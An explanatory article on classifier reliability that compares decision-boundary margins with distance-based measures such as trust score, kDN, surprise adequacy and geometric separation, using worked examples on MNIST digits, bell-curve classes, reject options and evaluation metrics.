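# Are inputs that lie between classes misclassified more often? What geometric separation says about classifier reliability

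## What does it mean for an input to lie between classes?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or assign a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today learn from examples. Their developers collect inputs whose class they already know, called training examples, and use an algorithm to adjust a model until it classifies most of them correctly. They then count how many errors the model makes on test examples, which they kept out of training.

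The field's usual example is handwritten digits. The standard collection, MNIST, holds 70,000 small grey-scale scans, each labeled from 0 to 9. Some people write a 4 with the top almost closed, and some write a 9 whose loop does not quite close. A person hesitates over a drawing halfway between the two, and one would expect a model to do badly on it as well. There is an old intuition that the same is true of every kind of input, so a classifier's mistakes should be concentrated among the inputs that lie between classes.

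An input can lie between classes only in a space where inputs have positions. An MNIST scan is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so its 784 brightness values fix a point in a 784-dimensional space, called the input space. Two scans are close together in this space when their pixels nearly agree. A neural network passes a scan through successive layers of arithmetic, each of which produces a new list of numbers. The list from one of the later layers gives the scan's position in another space, the feature space, where scans of the same digit usually sit close together even when their pixels differ.

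Some MNIST drawings can't be labeled reliably by any classifier. The label records the digit the writer meant, and, as Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon pointed out in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification via Collisions* (2024), two writers could make the same marks and mean different digits. They estimated that if a drawing meant as a 4 turned up again, it would have a 2.8% chance of being meant as a 9. The figure was 1.4% for 3 and 5, and below 1% for every other pair. For one ambiguous scan, they estimated a 52% probability of a 9 and 39% of a 4. Nobody can check these estimates against the true probabilities, which are unknown for real handwriting, but the pairs are the ones a reader would expect to be hard to tell apart.

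Classes overlap where inputs of more than one class actually occur in the same region. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class, must make mistakes there. On that scan, it would output 9 and, if the estimate is right, have a 48% chance of being wrong.

### Near the boundary, or near the wrong neighbours

In one sense, an input lies between classes when it is close to the model's decision boundary, the set of points where the model's top two classes tie. The distance from the input to the nearest such point is its margin. For example, a drawing is between 4 and 9 in this sense if a small change to its pixels would change the model's output from 4 to 9.

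The other definition uses distances to the training examples. It compares a new drawing's distance to the nearest training example of the class the model assigns it with its distance to the nearest training example of any other class. Chouraqui, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation based on Geometric Separation*, call an input "safe" if the first distance is smaller and "dangerous" otherwise. From these distances they compute a signed measure, separation, which is positive for safe inputs and zero or negative for dangerous ones. The model affects separation only through the class it assigns, so two models that both output 4 give the drawing the same separation, even if their decision boundaries differ.

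A one-dimensional example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose we score each drawing from 0 to 10 by how nearly closed its top is. The training 4s score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the training 9s score 8, 9 and 10, and the learning algorithm puts the boundary at 3.5. This model classifies every training example correctly.

The model labels a new drawing at 3.4 as a 4, with a margin of only 0.1. The drawing is still well separated, because the nearest training 4 is 0.4 away and the nearest 9 is 4.6 away. The model labels another drawing, at 5.4, as a 9 with a margin of 1.9, even though the nearest training 4 (2.4 away) is closer than the nearest 9 (2.6 away). The second drawing is riskier to classify despite its larger margin.

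If the boundary were at 5.5, midway between the two groups, the two measures would agree. A nearest-neighbour classifier always puts its boundary there because it copies the class of the closest training example, but other learning algorithms may put it elsewhere.

If a model puts a 4 and a 9 in different classes, there must be a boundary somewhere between them. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the argument for DNA sequences. If a classifier puts two sequences in different classes, its output must change at some step as one is turned into the other a single letter at a time. The same is true when a 4 is turned into a 9 pixel by pixel. The argument doesn't establish where along the way the output changes, and in hundreds of dimensions there are many possible paths between the two images.

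Attackers can flip a neural network's output on almost any image with a small, carefully chosen change. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) infer from this, in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, that the decision boundary runs close to almost every image. Random noise seldom flips the output, so the boundary must be close in a few directions and much farther away in most. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports measurements along a series of directions, ordered from nearest boundary to farthest. The change needed to reach the boundary became visible to the eye only beyond about the fiftieth direction for a network with ordinary training, and at about the twentieth for one trained to resist attacks.

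A plain 4 that is surrounded by training 4s and looks nothing like a 9 can therefore lie very near the boundary in input space.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) introduced Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of images made by blending a network's internal representations of two different digits and turning the blend back into an image. Each image therefore lies between classes in that network's feature space by construction. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio had about six people judge each image. The judges disagreed on 81% of the blended digits, against 40% of ordinary MNIST digits, so the blending did produce ambiguity. But they were unanimous on the remaining 19%, and on about a third of the images their majority choice differed from the label that a model had supplied. An image that lies between two digits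 in one network's feature space therefore often doesn't lie between them for a human reader.

### Three claims in one sentence

Chouraqui and colleagues tested tree-based models and neural networks, mostly on images, and report more errors on inputs with low separation, which they describe as "'on the edge' between multiple classifications", than on inputs that lie far from every other class. Their wording mixes two meanings of "between", because "on the edge" suggests closeness to the model's boundary, while they measured distance to training examples.

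The claim that inputs between classes are misclassified more often means that a classifier gets a larger fraction of them wrong than of other inputs (the rate claim). This does not imply the stronger claims that most of the classifier's errors lie between classes (the share claim) or that a distance can distinguish errors from correct predictions (the detection claim).

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 digits, of which 500 lie between classes by some measure. It misclassifies 20% of those 500 and 2% of the other 9,500. The rate claim holds, since the in-between digits are misclassified ten times as often. But they account for 100 errors, while the clear digits account for 190, about two thirds of the total. The share claim fails because the share depends on the number of in-between inputs as well as their error rate, and most inputs are usually not borderline.

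The detection claim is no better supported in this example. Sending the 500 in-between digits to a human checker catches 100 of the 290 errors, and the classifier had already labeled the other 400 digits correctly.

Most of a classifier's errors can fall on in-between inputs even when flagging those inputs would also flag many correct predictions. Pavlovic and colleagues' results for ordinary MNIST digits are an example, if human disagreement is taken to mark a digit as in-between. A small neural network trained on the original labels was 93.9% accurate on test digits that everybody read alike and 72.5% accurate on those where people differed. If the test digits divide in the same proportions as the whole set, every 1,000 digits include about 396 disputed ones with 109 errors and 604 undisputed ones with 37. The disputed digits then account for three quarters of the errors, but also for 287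 correct predictions, because so many digits are disputed.

*Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys* (2026) uses a support vector classifier, a model that looks for the widest gap between classes, to predict whether an alloy will be ductile. The misclassified alloys lay closer to the boundary, at a median distance of 0.745 against 1.233 for the others, and a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0002). The paper concludes that the model fails "primarily on borderline cases", but the two medians can't show that. Half of the misclassified alloys lay farther out than 0.745, and whether those count as borderline depends on the cutoff.

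*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) provides evidence for the detection claim. Its method sets the least certain predictions aside for a person to review. In one comparison, it set aside 34.5% of predictions and caught 72.5% of the errors. These percentages fit a test of about 310 predictions in which the method set aside 107, 37 of them wrong, and let through 203, 14 of them wrong. On those counts, picking 107 at random would have caught about 18 errors, so the score helps find errors, though 70 of the 107 predictions set aside were correct. The paper attributes the gain mainly to setting predictions aside and only modestly to its geometric scoring.

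### AUROC, AURC and ECE

Most experiments in this field summarize a score with one of three numbers. Four predictions are enough to calculate each. The confidence in the table could be a neural network's softmax confidence (the largest class probability it outputs) or a value derived from a distance. The table lists the predictions from most to least trusted.

| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome | Error rate from the top down to this row |
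|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right | 0 of 1 = 0 |
| B | 0.8 | wrong | 1 of 2 = 0.50 |
| C | 0.6 | right | 1 of 3 = 0.33 |
| D | 0.5 | wrong | 2 of 4 = 0.50 |

AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one. Here there are four ways to pair a correct prediction with a wrong one. A scores higher than both B and D, and C scores higher than D but lower than B, so the AUROC is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

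AUROC does not measure how many errors the classifier makes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method that changes the model as well as scoring it can therefore raise its AUROC by causing additional errors that are easy to spot.

They recommend AURC, the error rate on the predictions one keeps, averaged over all thresholds for discarding the least trusted. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that on a small sample, this means averaging the last column of the table. Here that gives (0 + 0.50 + 0.33 + 0.50) / 4, or about 0.33, and lower is better. Ranking both correct predictions first would lower it to 0.21. It cannot reach zero, because the two errors count in any order. A more accurate classifier can therefore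 have a better AURC even if it ranks its predictions worse.

AURC also weights some ranking mistakes more heavily than others. Swapping A and B, which puts a wrong prediction at the top of the list, raises AURC from 0.33 to 0.58. Swapping second and third place in the perfect order, which gives the order in the table, raises it by only half as much. Each swap lowers AUROC by 0.25. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this extra weight on confident errors as a defect and propose a variant that divides the number of errors among the kept predictions by the number of all predictions, including the discarded ones.

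Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. To compute it, we group predictions of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose A and B form one group and C and D another. A and B have an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.35. C and D have an average confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.05. Averaging these gaps, weighted by group size, gives an ECE of 0.20, where zero is perfect.

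Jaeger and colleagues stress that good calibration and good ranking are independent. If all four predictions get a confidence of 0.5, the ECE is zero because half of them are right, but the score no longer distinguishes between them. If the two correct predictions get 0.99 and 0.98 and the two wrong ones get 0.97 and 0.96, the ranking is perfect, but the ECE is 0.475 with all four in one group. Chouraqui and colleagues report their main results as ECE, so those results are evidence about whether a distance can yield a calibrated probability, and only indirect evidence about the detection claim.

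ECE uses only the probability of the top class, as Pavlovic and colleagues note, and ignores the rest of the distribution. This matters especially for inputs that lie between classes. One model might give the ambiguous drawing 52% for a 9 and 39% for a 4, while another gives 52% for a 9 and spreads the remainder evenly over the other nine digits. Both get the same ECE, although only the first model's probabilities place the drawing between a 4 and a 9.

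## Why should errors gather near a boundary?

We can expect more errors near a boundary for two reasons. The classes may overlap there, so any classifier will make some mistakes. Or the classes may not overlap at all, but the learning algorithm has put its boundary in the wrong place, so the classifier misclassifies everything between its boundary and the correct one.

### Overlapping classes

The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable class for each input, so its chance of error there is one minus that class's probability. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, prove that no classifier can have a lower chance of error at any input. If there are two classes and the second has probability η, the chance of error is the smaller of η and 1 − η. It is zero where the class is certain and rises to one half where η = 1/2. The Bayes-optimal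 classifier switches classes where η = 1/2, so its boundary runs through the points where it is most likely to err.

In a three-way tie the best classifier errs two thirds of the time, and in a ten-way tie 90% of the time. With more than two classes, though, an input off the boundary can be misclassified more often than one on it. An input with class probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% lies on the boundary, and the best classifier errs on it half the time. An input with 40%, 30% and 30% lies off the boundary, and the best classifier errs on it 60% of the time.

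An example with two equally common classes shows how quickly errors become less likely away from the boundary. Each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1 and a mean of −1 for class A or +1 for class B. The curves cross at 0, so the best boundary is there. The odds of B against A at a point x are e^(2x), so the best classifier's chance of error at distance d from the boundary is 1/(1 + e^(2d)). That is 50% at the boundary, 27% at a distance of 0.5, 12% at 1 and 2% at 2.

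In this example, the classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time overall. About 24% of inputs lie within 0.5 of the boundary, and they account for about 58% of its errors, but the classifier gets 62% of those nearby inputs right. Ranking its predictions by distance from the boundary separates errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of about 0.80. Wherever classes overlap, some errors look just like correct predictions, and no other score computed from the input can beat 0.80 here because the distance gives the exact chance of error.

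Mhaskar and O'Dowd (2026) give a two-dimensional example in *A signal separation view of classification*. They drew 1,000 points along a circle and 1,000 along an ellipse that crosses it, then shifted every point by a little random noise (standard deviation 0.05). Their algorithm obtains the labels of a few points and spreads each label to nearby points. Most of its mistakes fell near the crossings, where a point could easily have come from either shape. They judged this from a plot and did not count errors by distance, and they chose the algorithm's settings on the same data.

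How much classes overlap depends on which features the classifier is given. Devroye and colleagues imagine a student who passes a course if hours of television, beers per day, and an intangible score for things like laziness add up to less than 7. A classifier given all three can predict the result without error. Without the intangible score, the lowest achievable error rate is 2.0%. It rises to 2.2% with television alone, and to 3.0% with no features, when the classifier always predicts a pass.

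But overlap makes errors gather near the boundary only if η passes through one half gradually. Suppose a clerk flips 10% of all labels at random. Then η jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the boundary, and the best classifier errs on 10% of inputs both near the boundary and far from it.

### A boundary in the wrong place

If the classes don't overlap, the best achievable error is zero, and every mistake comes from the classifier having learned the wrong boundary. Measurements suggest that the classes in some common image collections have almost no overlap.

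Each drawing of a 4 or a 9 gets a score from 0 to 10 for how nearly closed its top is. The training 4s scored up to 3, the training 9s scored 8 or more, and the model put its boundary at 3.5. Suppose every drawing below 5.5 is actually a 4 and every drawing above it is a 9. The model then mislabels every 4 that scores between 3.5 and 5.5 and makes no other errors.

If drawings are spread evenly over this range, half of those at any given distance up to 2 from the model's boundary are misclassified, namely those on the 9 side, and none farther away are. The drawing at 5.4 is misclassified despite its margin of 1.9, while the drawing at 3.4 is classified correctly with a margin of only 0.1. So in this example the margin separates the risky zone from the safe one, but it can't be used to tell which drawings inside the risky zone are misclassified.

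More training examples should make the strip narrower. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks*, worked out how quickly this happens when the training labels contain no mistakes. The rate depends mainly on how regular the true boundary is. For boundaries that, roughly speaking, vary mainly along a few directions, the best possible error shrinks at a rate that hardly depends on the number of dimensions. With many dimensions, the error is roughly proportional to the inverse cube root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about eight times as many. They show that suitable deep networks come close to this rate, and no algorithm can guarantee a faster one for all such boundaries.

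A classifier may make errors both because the classes overlap and because its boundary is misplaced. Devroye and colleagues show that, with two classes, a learned classifier's error rate exceeds the best achievable rate only because of inputs on which it disagrees with the best classifier. At each such input, the chance of error is higher by |2η − 1|, where η is the probability that the input belongs to the first class. Disagreements where η is close to 1/2 therefore add very little error. In the bell-curve example, if the learned boundary is at 0.5 instead of 0, the classifier disagrees with the best one on 12% of inputs, but its error rate rises only from 15.9% to 18.8%.

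The misplaced boundary still has errors gathered around it. Just to the left of 0.5, the model outputs A although B has a probability of 73%, so it errs 73% of the time. Just to the right, it outputs B and errs 27% of the time. The two rates average 50% because the model errs with probability η on one side and 1 − η on the other. So a two-class model errs about half the time on inputs right next to its boundary, wherever that boundary is.

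This argument has two conditions. First, η must not jump at the boundary. For example, a perfectly placed boundary between classes that don't overlap has no errors beside it. Second, inputs must be about equally common on both sides. This matters a lot for images, because attackers can find a boundary very close to almost every image. If natural images rarely fall just across that boundary, being close to it in that direction is a poor guide to the chance of error.

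### Refusing the doubtful inputs

If errors gather where η is near one half, a classifier could decline to answer there. The standard rule, from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is to reject an input when its largest class probability is below a threshold.

The threshold depends on the loss assigned to a refusal. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) restates the rule as refusing an input when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from refusing. If the loss from asking a person is a fifth of the loss from a mistake, the classifier should refuse every input on which its chance of error is above 20%. Devroye and colleagues include the optimality result for two classes as an exercise. It states that any other rule that refuses no more inputs than Chow's has at least as high an error rate on the inputs it keeps.

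In the bell-curve example, Chow's rule refuses a band centred on the boundary. The table shows what bands of different widths achieve.

| Refuse inputs within this distance of the boundary | Cost of a refusal at which this band is best (a mistake costs 1) | Share of inputs refused | Share of errors caught | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no refusals | 0.5 or more | 0% | 0% | 15.9% |
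| 0.5 | 0.27 | 24% | 58% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 48% | 86% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 84% | 99% | 0.8% |

To catch 86% of the errors, the classifier has to hand over almost half of its inputs, and it would have classified 72% of those correctly. This is the best trade-off possible with these inputs.

Chow also showed that, if the class probabilities are correct, one can calculate the error rate without labels, using only the refusal rate at each threshold. Suppose we start by refusing every input and then gradually lower the threshold. Each newly accepted input has a largest class probability equal to the current threshold, so its chance of error is one minus the threshold, and we can add up the expected errors as we go.

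Real classifiers have to estimate those probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. The bell-curve example shows why that could help. Suppose again that the algorithm has put the boundary at 0.5, and the classifier refuses everything within 0.5 of it. It refuses 24% of inputs, as it would with a band around the true tie, but its error rate on the rest is 11.9% instead of 8.8%. We could restore the correct band by refusing inputs labeled A if they lie within 1 of the learned boundary and accepting all inputs labeled B, but we'd need labeled examples that reveal the mistake to choose those thresholds.

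### What a nearest-neighbour classifier loses

A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example without estimating a probability. Where classes overlap, that label is partly a matter of luck, which can cause extra errors. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, with enough training examples, the classifier's error rate is still at most twice the best achievable one.

As the training set grows, the nearest neighbour gets closer to the new input, until both have practically the same η. Their labels are then like two independent tosses of the same biased coin. The classifier errs when the tosses differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). This is never more than twice the smaller of η and 1 − η. Averaging over all inputs gives a slightly tighter bound of 2L(1 − L) on the nearest-neighbour error rate, where L is the best achievable error rate. Cover and Hart assumed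 some conditions on the data, which Devroye (1981) removed in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*.

| Distance from the tie | Best classifier's error | Nearest neighbour's error, with unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 39% |
| 1 | 12% | 21% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 3.5% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier errs on 22.5% of inputs in the bell-curve example, compared with 15.9% for the best classifier and an upper bound of 26.7%. At the tie itself, both classifiers are wrong half the time. The gap between them is widest at a distance of about 0.55 from the tie, where the best classifier errs 25% of the time and the nearest-neighbour classifier 37.5%. Farther out, the nearest-neighbour classifier makes nearly twice as many errors as the best classifier, but both error rates are low. Its errors are therefore somewhat less concentrated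 near the tie, with half of them lying within 0.5 of it, compared with 58% of the best classifier's.

Taking a majority vote among several neighbours reduces the loss. According to Devroye and colleagues, the limiting error with k neighbours (k odd) is at most 1 + √(2/k) times the best achievable error. Stone showed in 1977 that the loss vanishes if the number of neighbours grows with the training set, but more slowly.

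### How much data lies near the tie

Whether a high error rate near the boundary matters depends on how many inputs are there. Statisticians have a standard way of stating this, which goes back to Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth discrimination analysis*. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, write it as

P(0 < |η − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C · t^α for every t > 0.

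The left side is the share of inputs whose class probability η is within t of one half, leaving out exact ties. The right side sets how fast this share must shrink as t gets smaller. If α = 0, the condition imposes no restriction. As α grows, near-ties become rarer, and at α = ∞ there are none, because η stays at least some fixed amount away from one half. The inequality is usually called the margin condition, but its other name, the low noise condition, is better, because it limits how many inputs have nearly tied probabilities and does not involve distances.

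The bell-curve example has α = 1. About 9.8% of its inputs have a class probability within 0.1 of one half, and about 4.9% have one within 0.05, so halving the distance t halves the share.

The margin condition governs how quickly a classifier can approach the best achievable error. Suppose a model estimates η everywhere to within some small error δ and picks the class its estimate favors. It can disagree with the best classifier only where η is within δ of one half. By the margin condition, that is at most a share C · δ^α of inputs. Each disagreement adds at most 2δ to the chance of error, so the total extra error is at most 2C · δ^(1+α). In the bell-curve example, a model that estimates η to within 0.1 could disagree with the best classifier on 9.8% of inputs, which adds at most about 2 percentage points of error. Halving δ to 0.05 cuts that limit to about 0.5 points, a quarter as much.

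Classification can be much easier than estimating probabilities. Mammen and Tsybakov found that the extra error can shrink faster than 1/√n, the usual limit for estimates from noisy data, where n is the number of training examples. Audibert and Tsybakov quote a formula for classifiers that minimize training error. When the true boundary is very smooth, it gives rates of roughly n^(−1/2) for α = 0, n^(−2/3) for α = 1 and n^(−1) for very large α, where a larger α means fewer inputs with nearly even class probabilities. Cutting the extra error tenfold would then take about 100, 32 and 10 times as many examples, respectively. Audibert and Tsybakov also disproved the conjecture that 1/n was the limit, by constructing classifiers that estimate the class probabilities first and achieve a faster rate when those probabilities vary smoothly enough.

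But these rates can be extremely slow in high dimensions. If we know only that η is smooth to degree β in d dimensions, and assume nothing about near-ties, the extra error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of training examples. With β = 1 and the 784 dimensions of an MNIST scan, the exponent is −1/786, so halving the extra error could take 2^786 times as many examples. Models learn to read digits from tens of thousands of scans, so real digits must be far more regular than this worst case.

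The same condition is a reason to doubt that most errors lie between classes, because fewer inputs lie near the tie as α increases.

### From probability to distance

The first mechanism is about true class probabilities, which nobody observes. We can measure distance from the boundary instead, but it is a good substitute only if η changes steadily with that distance in the space where we measure it.

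Inputs at different distances from the boundary can be equally likely to be misclassified. In an example from Devroye and colleagues, a student who studies x hours a week passes with probability x/(c + x), where c is the number of hours at which passing and failing are equally likely. Let c be 10. A student who studies 2.5 hours has a 20% chance of passing, and one who studies 40 hours has an 80% chance, so the best classifier has a 20% chance of error on each. But the first student is 7.5 hours from the boundary and the second is 30 hours from it. If we judged reliability by distance, we would consider the first prediction far more doubtful. On a logarithmic scale, the two students are equally far from the boundary, because each one's hours differ from 10 by a factor of four.

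So the choice of space matters even when it doesn't change the classes. Devroye and colleagues also show that no transformation of the inputs can lower the best achievable error, since a transformation can destroy information but not add any. A neural network therefore cannot remove class overlap by moving inputs into its feature space, but it can rearrange them so that distances follow class probabilities more closely than in raw pixel space.

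The Cover and Hart result holds for any distribution of the data and, according to Devroye and colleagues, for a wide variety of distance measures, but it describes a training set that grows without limit. They note that the smoothness of η affects only how quickly the error approaches its limit. That speed is what matters when the training set is fixed. If the nearest training example is far away, its class probabilities may be quite different from those of the new input, and the distance to it is then little help in judging whether the prediction is correct. This is why theorems that connect distances to correctness, such as the one behind the trust score (a distance-based measure of reliability), need assumptions about how regular the data are.

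The theory applies to training sets that are large enough and come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. Otherwise, the learned boundary may be far from the true one. Suppose a few people write their 9s with the top wide open, and none of them contributed to the training set. Their 9s would score about 1 on the closed-top scale, well within the range of the 4s. If the scan as a whole shows that these are 9s, the true boundary bends around them, but the learned boundary does not. The model will label them all as 4s, with a margin of 2.5.

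## How is an input's position between classes measured?

Some measures use an input's distances to training examples, and others use its distance to the model's decision boundary. The measures that use training examples are easiest to compare on a small case. Suppose each input has two features, so it is a point in a plane. The training set has one example of class A, at (0, 1), and one of class B, at (2, 0). These examples are √5, or about 2.24, apart. The model assigns class A to a new input at (0, 0), which is 1 away from the A example and 2 away from the B example.

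### Counting neighbours

The simplest measure ignores how large the distances are and counts how many of the input's nearest training examples belong to another class. *A white-box analysis on the writer-independent dichotomy transformation* (2020), a study of handwritten signature verification, defines it as

kDN(x) = (number of the k nearest training examples whose label differs from x's label) / k,

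where kDN stands for k-disagreeing neighbours. If the input at (0, 0) really belongs to A, its kDN is 0 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2. If it belongs to B, the values are 1 and 0.5. Aceña, Lancho and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic disagreeing neighbors*, studied the effect of k on 65 two-class datasets and proposed a successor that tracks classifier performance more steadily.

Computing kDN requires the input's true label, which is available for a test set but not for a new input in use. Using kDN to study the errors of a classifier that takes a majority vote among the same k neighbours is also circular. With two classes and an odd k, that vote is wrong exactly when more than half of the neighbours disagree with the true label, so all the classifier's errors have a kDN above one half by definition. High kDN among the errors is a finding only for other kinds of classifier.

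*A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (2023) avoids using the input's true label by scoring how mixed its neighbours' labels are. This score can differ greatly from kDN. For example, if the ten nearest training examples to a 9 with a wide-open top are all 4s, its kDN is 1, the highest possible value, but its neighbours' labels are not mixed at all.

The same paper also uses disjunct size, a measure that doesn't involve distances. A decision tree sorts the training examples into groups by asking a series of questions about their features. Disjunct size is one less than the size of the input's group, divided by one less than the size of the largest group. If the input lands in a group of 3 and the largest group has 101 members, the value is 2/100, or 0.02. A small value means that the tree divided the space finely around the input, as it must where two classes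 interlock.

### Ratios of distances

A count gives a neighbour at distance 1 the same weight as a neighbour at distance 50. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a ratio of distances, which they call the trust score:

trust score(x) = (distance from x to the nearest other class) / (distance from x to the predicted class).

In the example, the score is 2/1 = 2. If the model had output B, the score would be 1/2 = 0.5. A score above 1 means the predicted class is also the nearest one, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would give the same answer as the model.

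Before measuring these distances, the algorithm drops the fraction α of training examples in each class that lie farthest from their kth nearest neighbour in that class. These examples lie where the class is sparse, and some may be outliers. Jiang and colleagues fix k at 10 and choose α by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out parts of the training data. They skip this filtering step for larger image collections.

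Suppose the training set also contains an A at (0.5, 0) mislabeled as a B, while the real Bs are close together around (2, 0). Without the filter, the nearest "B" is 0.5 away, and the trust score for the prediction A falls from 2 to 0.5. The mislabeled example is far from the real Bs, so the filter removes it and the score returns to 2.

But the filter can also remove genuine examples of a rare style. If a few people write their 9s with the top wide open, those scans lie far from the other 9s as well. If the filter drops them and the model then labels a new open-topped 9 as a 4, the trust score will be high, even though the training set contained examples that would have exposed the mistake.

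Conformal prediction, a technique that outputs a set of possible labels and limits how often the set misses the right one, can use a measure closely related to the trust score. For each label, its nearest-neighbour version divides the distance to the nearest example with that label by the distance to the nearest example with any other label, so a low ratio means the label fits well. In our example the ratio is 0.5 for A and 2 for B. For the predicted label, this ratio is one divided by the trust score without the filter. Jiang and colleagues compare the trust score with another ratio, the distance to the nearest class divided by the distance to the second nearest. That ratio is 0.5 here whichever class the model outputs, so it can show that an input is between classes but not that the model has picked the wrong one.

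Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, were looking for inputs on which to test neural networks, and they regard inputs near a class boundary as especially valuable for this. They represent each input by its activation trace, the list of values that the network's neurons take when it processes the input. Distance-based surprise adequacy then takes three steps:

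1. Find the training example nearest to the input among those that the network puts in the same class. This is the reference example.
2. Find the training example nearest to the reference example among those that the network puts in other classes.
3. Divide the distance in step 1 by the distance in step 2.

If the points in our example are activation traces, the reference example is the A at (0, 1), and the result is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the network had predicted B, the reference example would be the B at (2, 0), and the result would be 2/√5, or about 0.89. Higher values mean a more surprising input. Unlike with the trust score, a value of 1 has no special meaning, because step 2 measures distance from the reference example, not from the input. Predicting B, for instance, gives a value below 1 even though the A example is closer to the input.

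Kim and colleagues group training examples by the class the network outputs for them, while Jiang and colleagues group them by label. The groupings differ only on training examples that the network misclassifies. For instance, if the network outputs A for the mislabeled example at (0.5, 0), Kim and colleagues' method groups it with the A examples. It then becomes the reference example, and the surprise adequacy is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Grouping by label would give 0.89.

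Surprise adequacy can be slow to compute for a whole test set. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) point out in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* that the number of distance calculations is quadratic. They released an equivalent program that reduces the time by up to 97%.

### What the trust score's theorem covers

Jiang and colleagues support the trust score with a theorem about high-density regions. A class's high-density region is the part of the space that remains after removing the sparsest fraction α of the class, and the filtered training examples serve as an estimate of it. The theorem assumes that if an input is sufficiently closer to the region of class i than to the region of class j, then i is more probable than j at that input. Sufficiently closer means that the distance to i's region is less than 1 − γ times the distance to j's region, for some fixed γ.

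Under this assumption and some conditions on how regular the classes are, the following holds with high probability once the training set is large enough, for all inputs and all classifiers at once:

- If the trust score is below 1 − γ, minus a correction, the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier.
- If one divided by the trust score is below 1 − γ, minus a similar correction, the classifier agrees with it.

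With γ = 0.2 and no correction, a score below 0.8 implies disagreement and a score above 1.25 implies agreement. The theorem doesn't cover scores between these values.

The corrections allow for errors in estimating the regions, and they shrink as the training set grows, though the proven rate is slow. If the inputs lie on or near a d-dimensional surface, the bound on the estimation error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of training examples. For d = 10, halving the bound takes at least 2^20 (about a million) times as many examples. The rate depends on d, not on the number of raw features, and the actual error may shrink faster than the bound.

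A prediction that agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier can still be wrong, because that classifier also errs where classes overlap. Jiang and colleagues write that the score can predict "when the classifier is making an unreasonable decision" but that the theorem doesn't guarantee it can predict misclassification.

The theorem also can't be applied where the high-density regions of two classes overlap, because an input there is at distance zero from both and the ratio is undefined. In practice, both distances are then very small, and which one is smaller depends partly on chance. Another limit is that the theorem assumes the nearer class is more probable, which is a large part of the intuition we want to test. It proves that if this assumption holds for the regions, a score computed from a finite training set can make use of it.

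### Separation as a radius

An input is safe if its nearest training example belongs to the predicted class, and dangerous otherwise. Chouraqui and colleagues define a safe input's separation as the radius of the largest ball around it in which every point is closer to the predicted class than to any other. A dangerous input's separation is minus the radius of the largest ball around it in which no point is closer to the predicted class. For a safe input, separation therefore equals the margin of a nearest-neighbour classifier at that input, even if a neural network made the prediction.

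In our example, the points equally far from the A example and the B example form a straight line, the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. All points on the input's side of this line are closer to the A example, so the separation is the distance from the input to the line.

The input's distance to the bisector can be calculated from the squared distance between a point y and B, minus the squared distance between y and A. This difference is positive on A's side of the bisector and zero on the bisector. The y² terms cancel, so the difference changes at a constant rate as y moves in a straight line. The rate is greatest when y moves at right angles to the bisector, where it is twice the distance between A and B, or 2√5 (about 4.47), per unit moved. At the input, the difference is 4 − 1 = 3, so the shortest move to the bisector is 3/(2√5), or about 0.67. That move ends at (0.6,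 −0.3), which is about 1.43 from both examples.

With many training examples, Chouraqui and colleagues use the formula

separation(x) = min over x″ of max over x′ of [d²(x, x″) − d²(x, x′)] / [2 · d(x′, x″)],

where d is ordinary straight-line distance, x′ runs over the training examples of the predicted class, and x″ runs over all the others. The fraction is the distance to the bisector between x′ and x″. A point is safe from a rival x″ as long as at least one x′ is closer to it, so for each rival the formula uses the x′ whose bisector is farthest away. It then takes the smallest result over all rivals.

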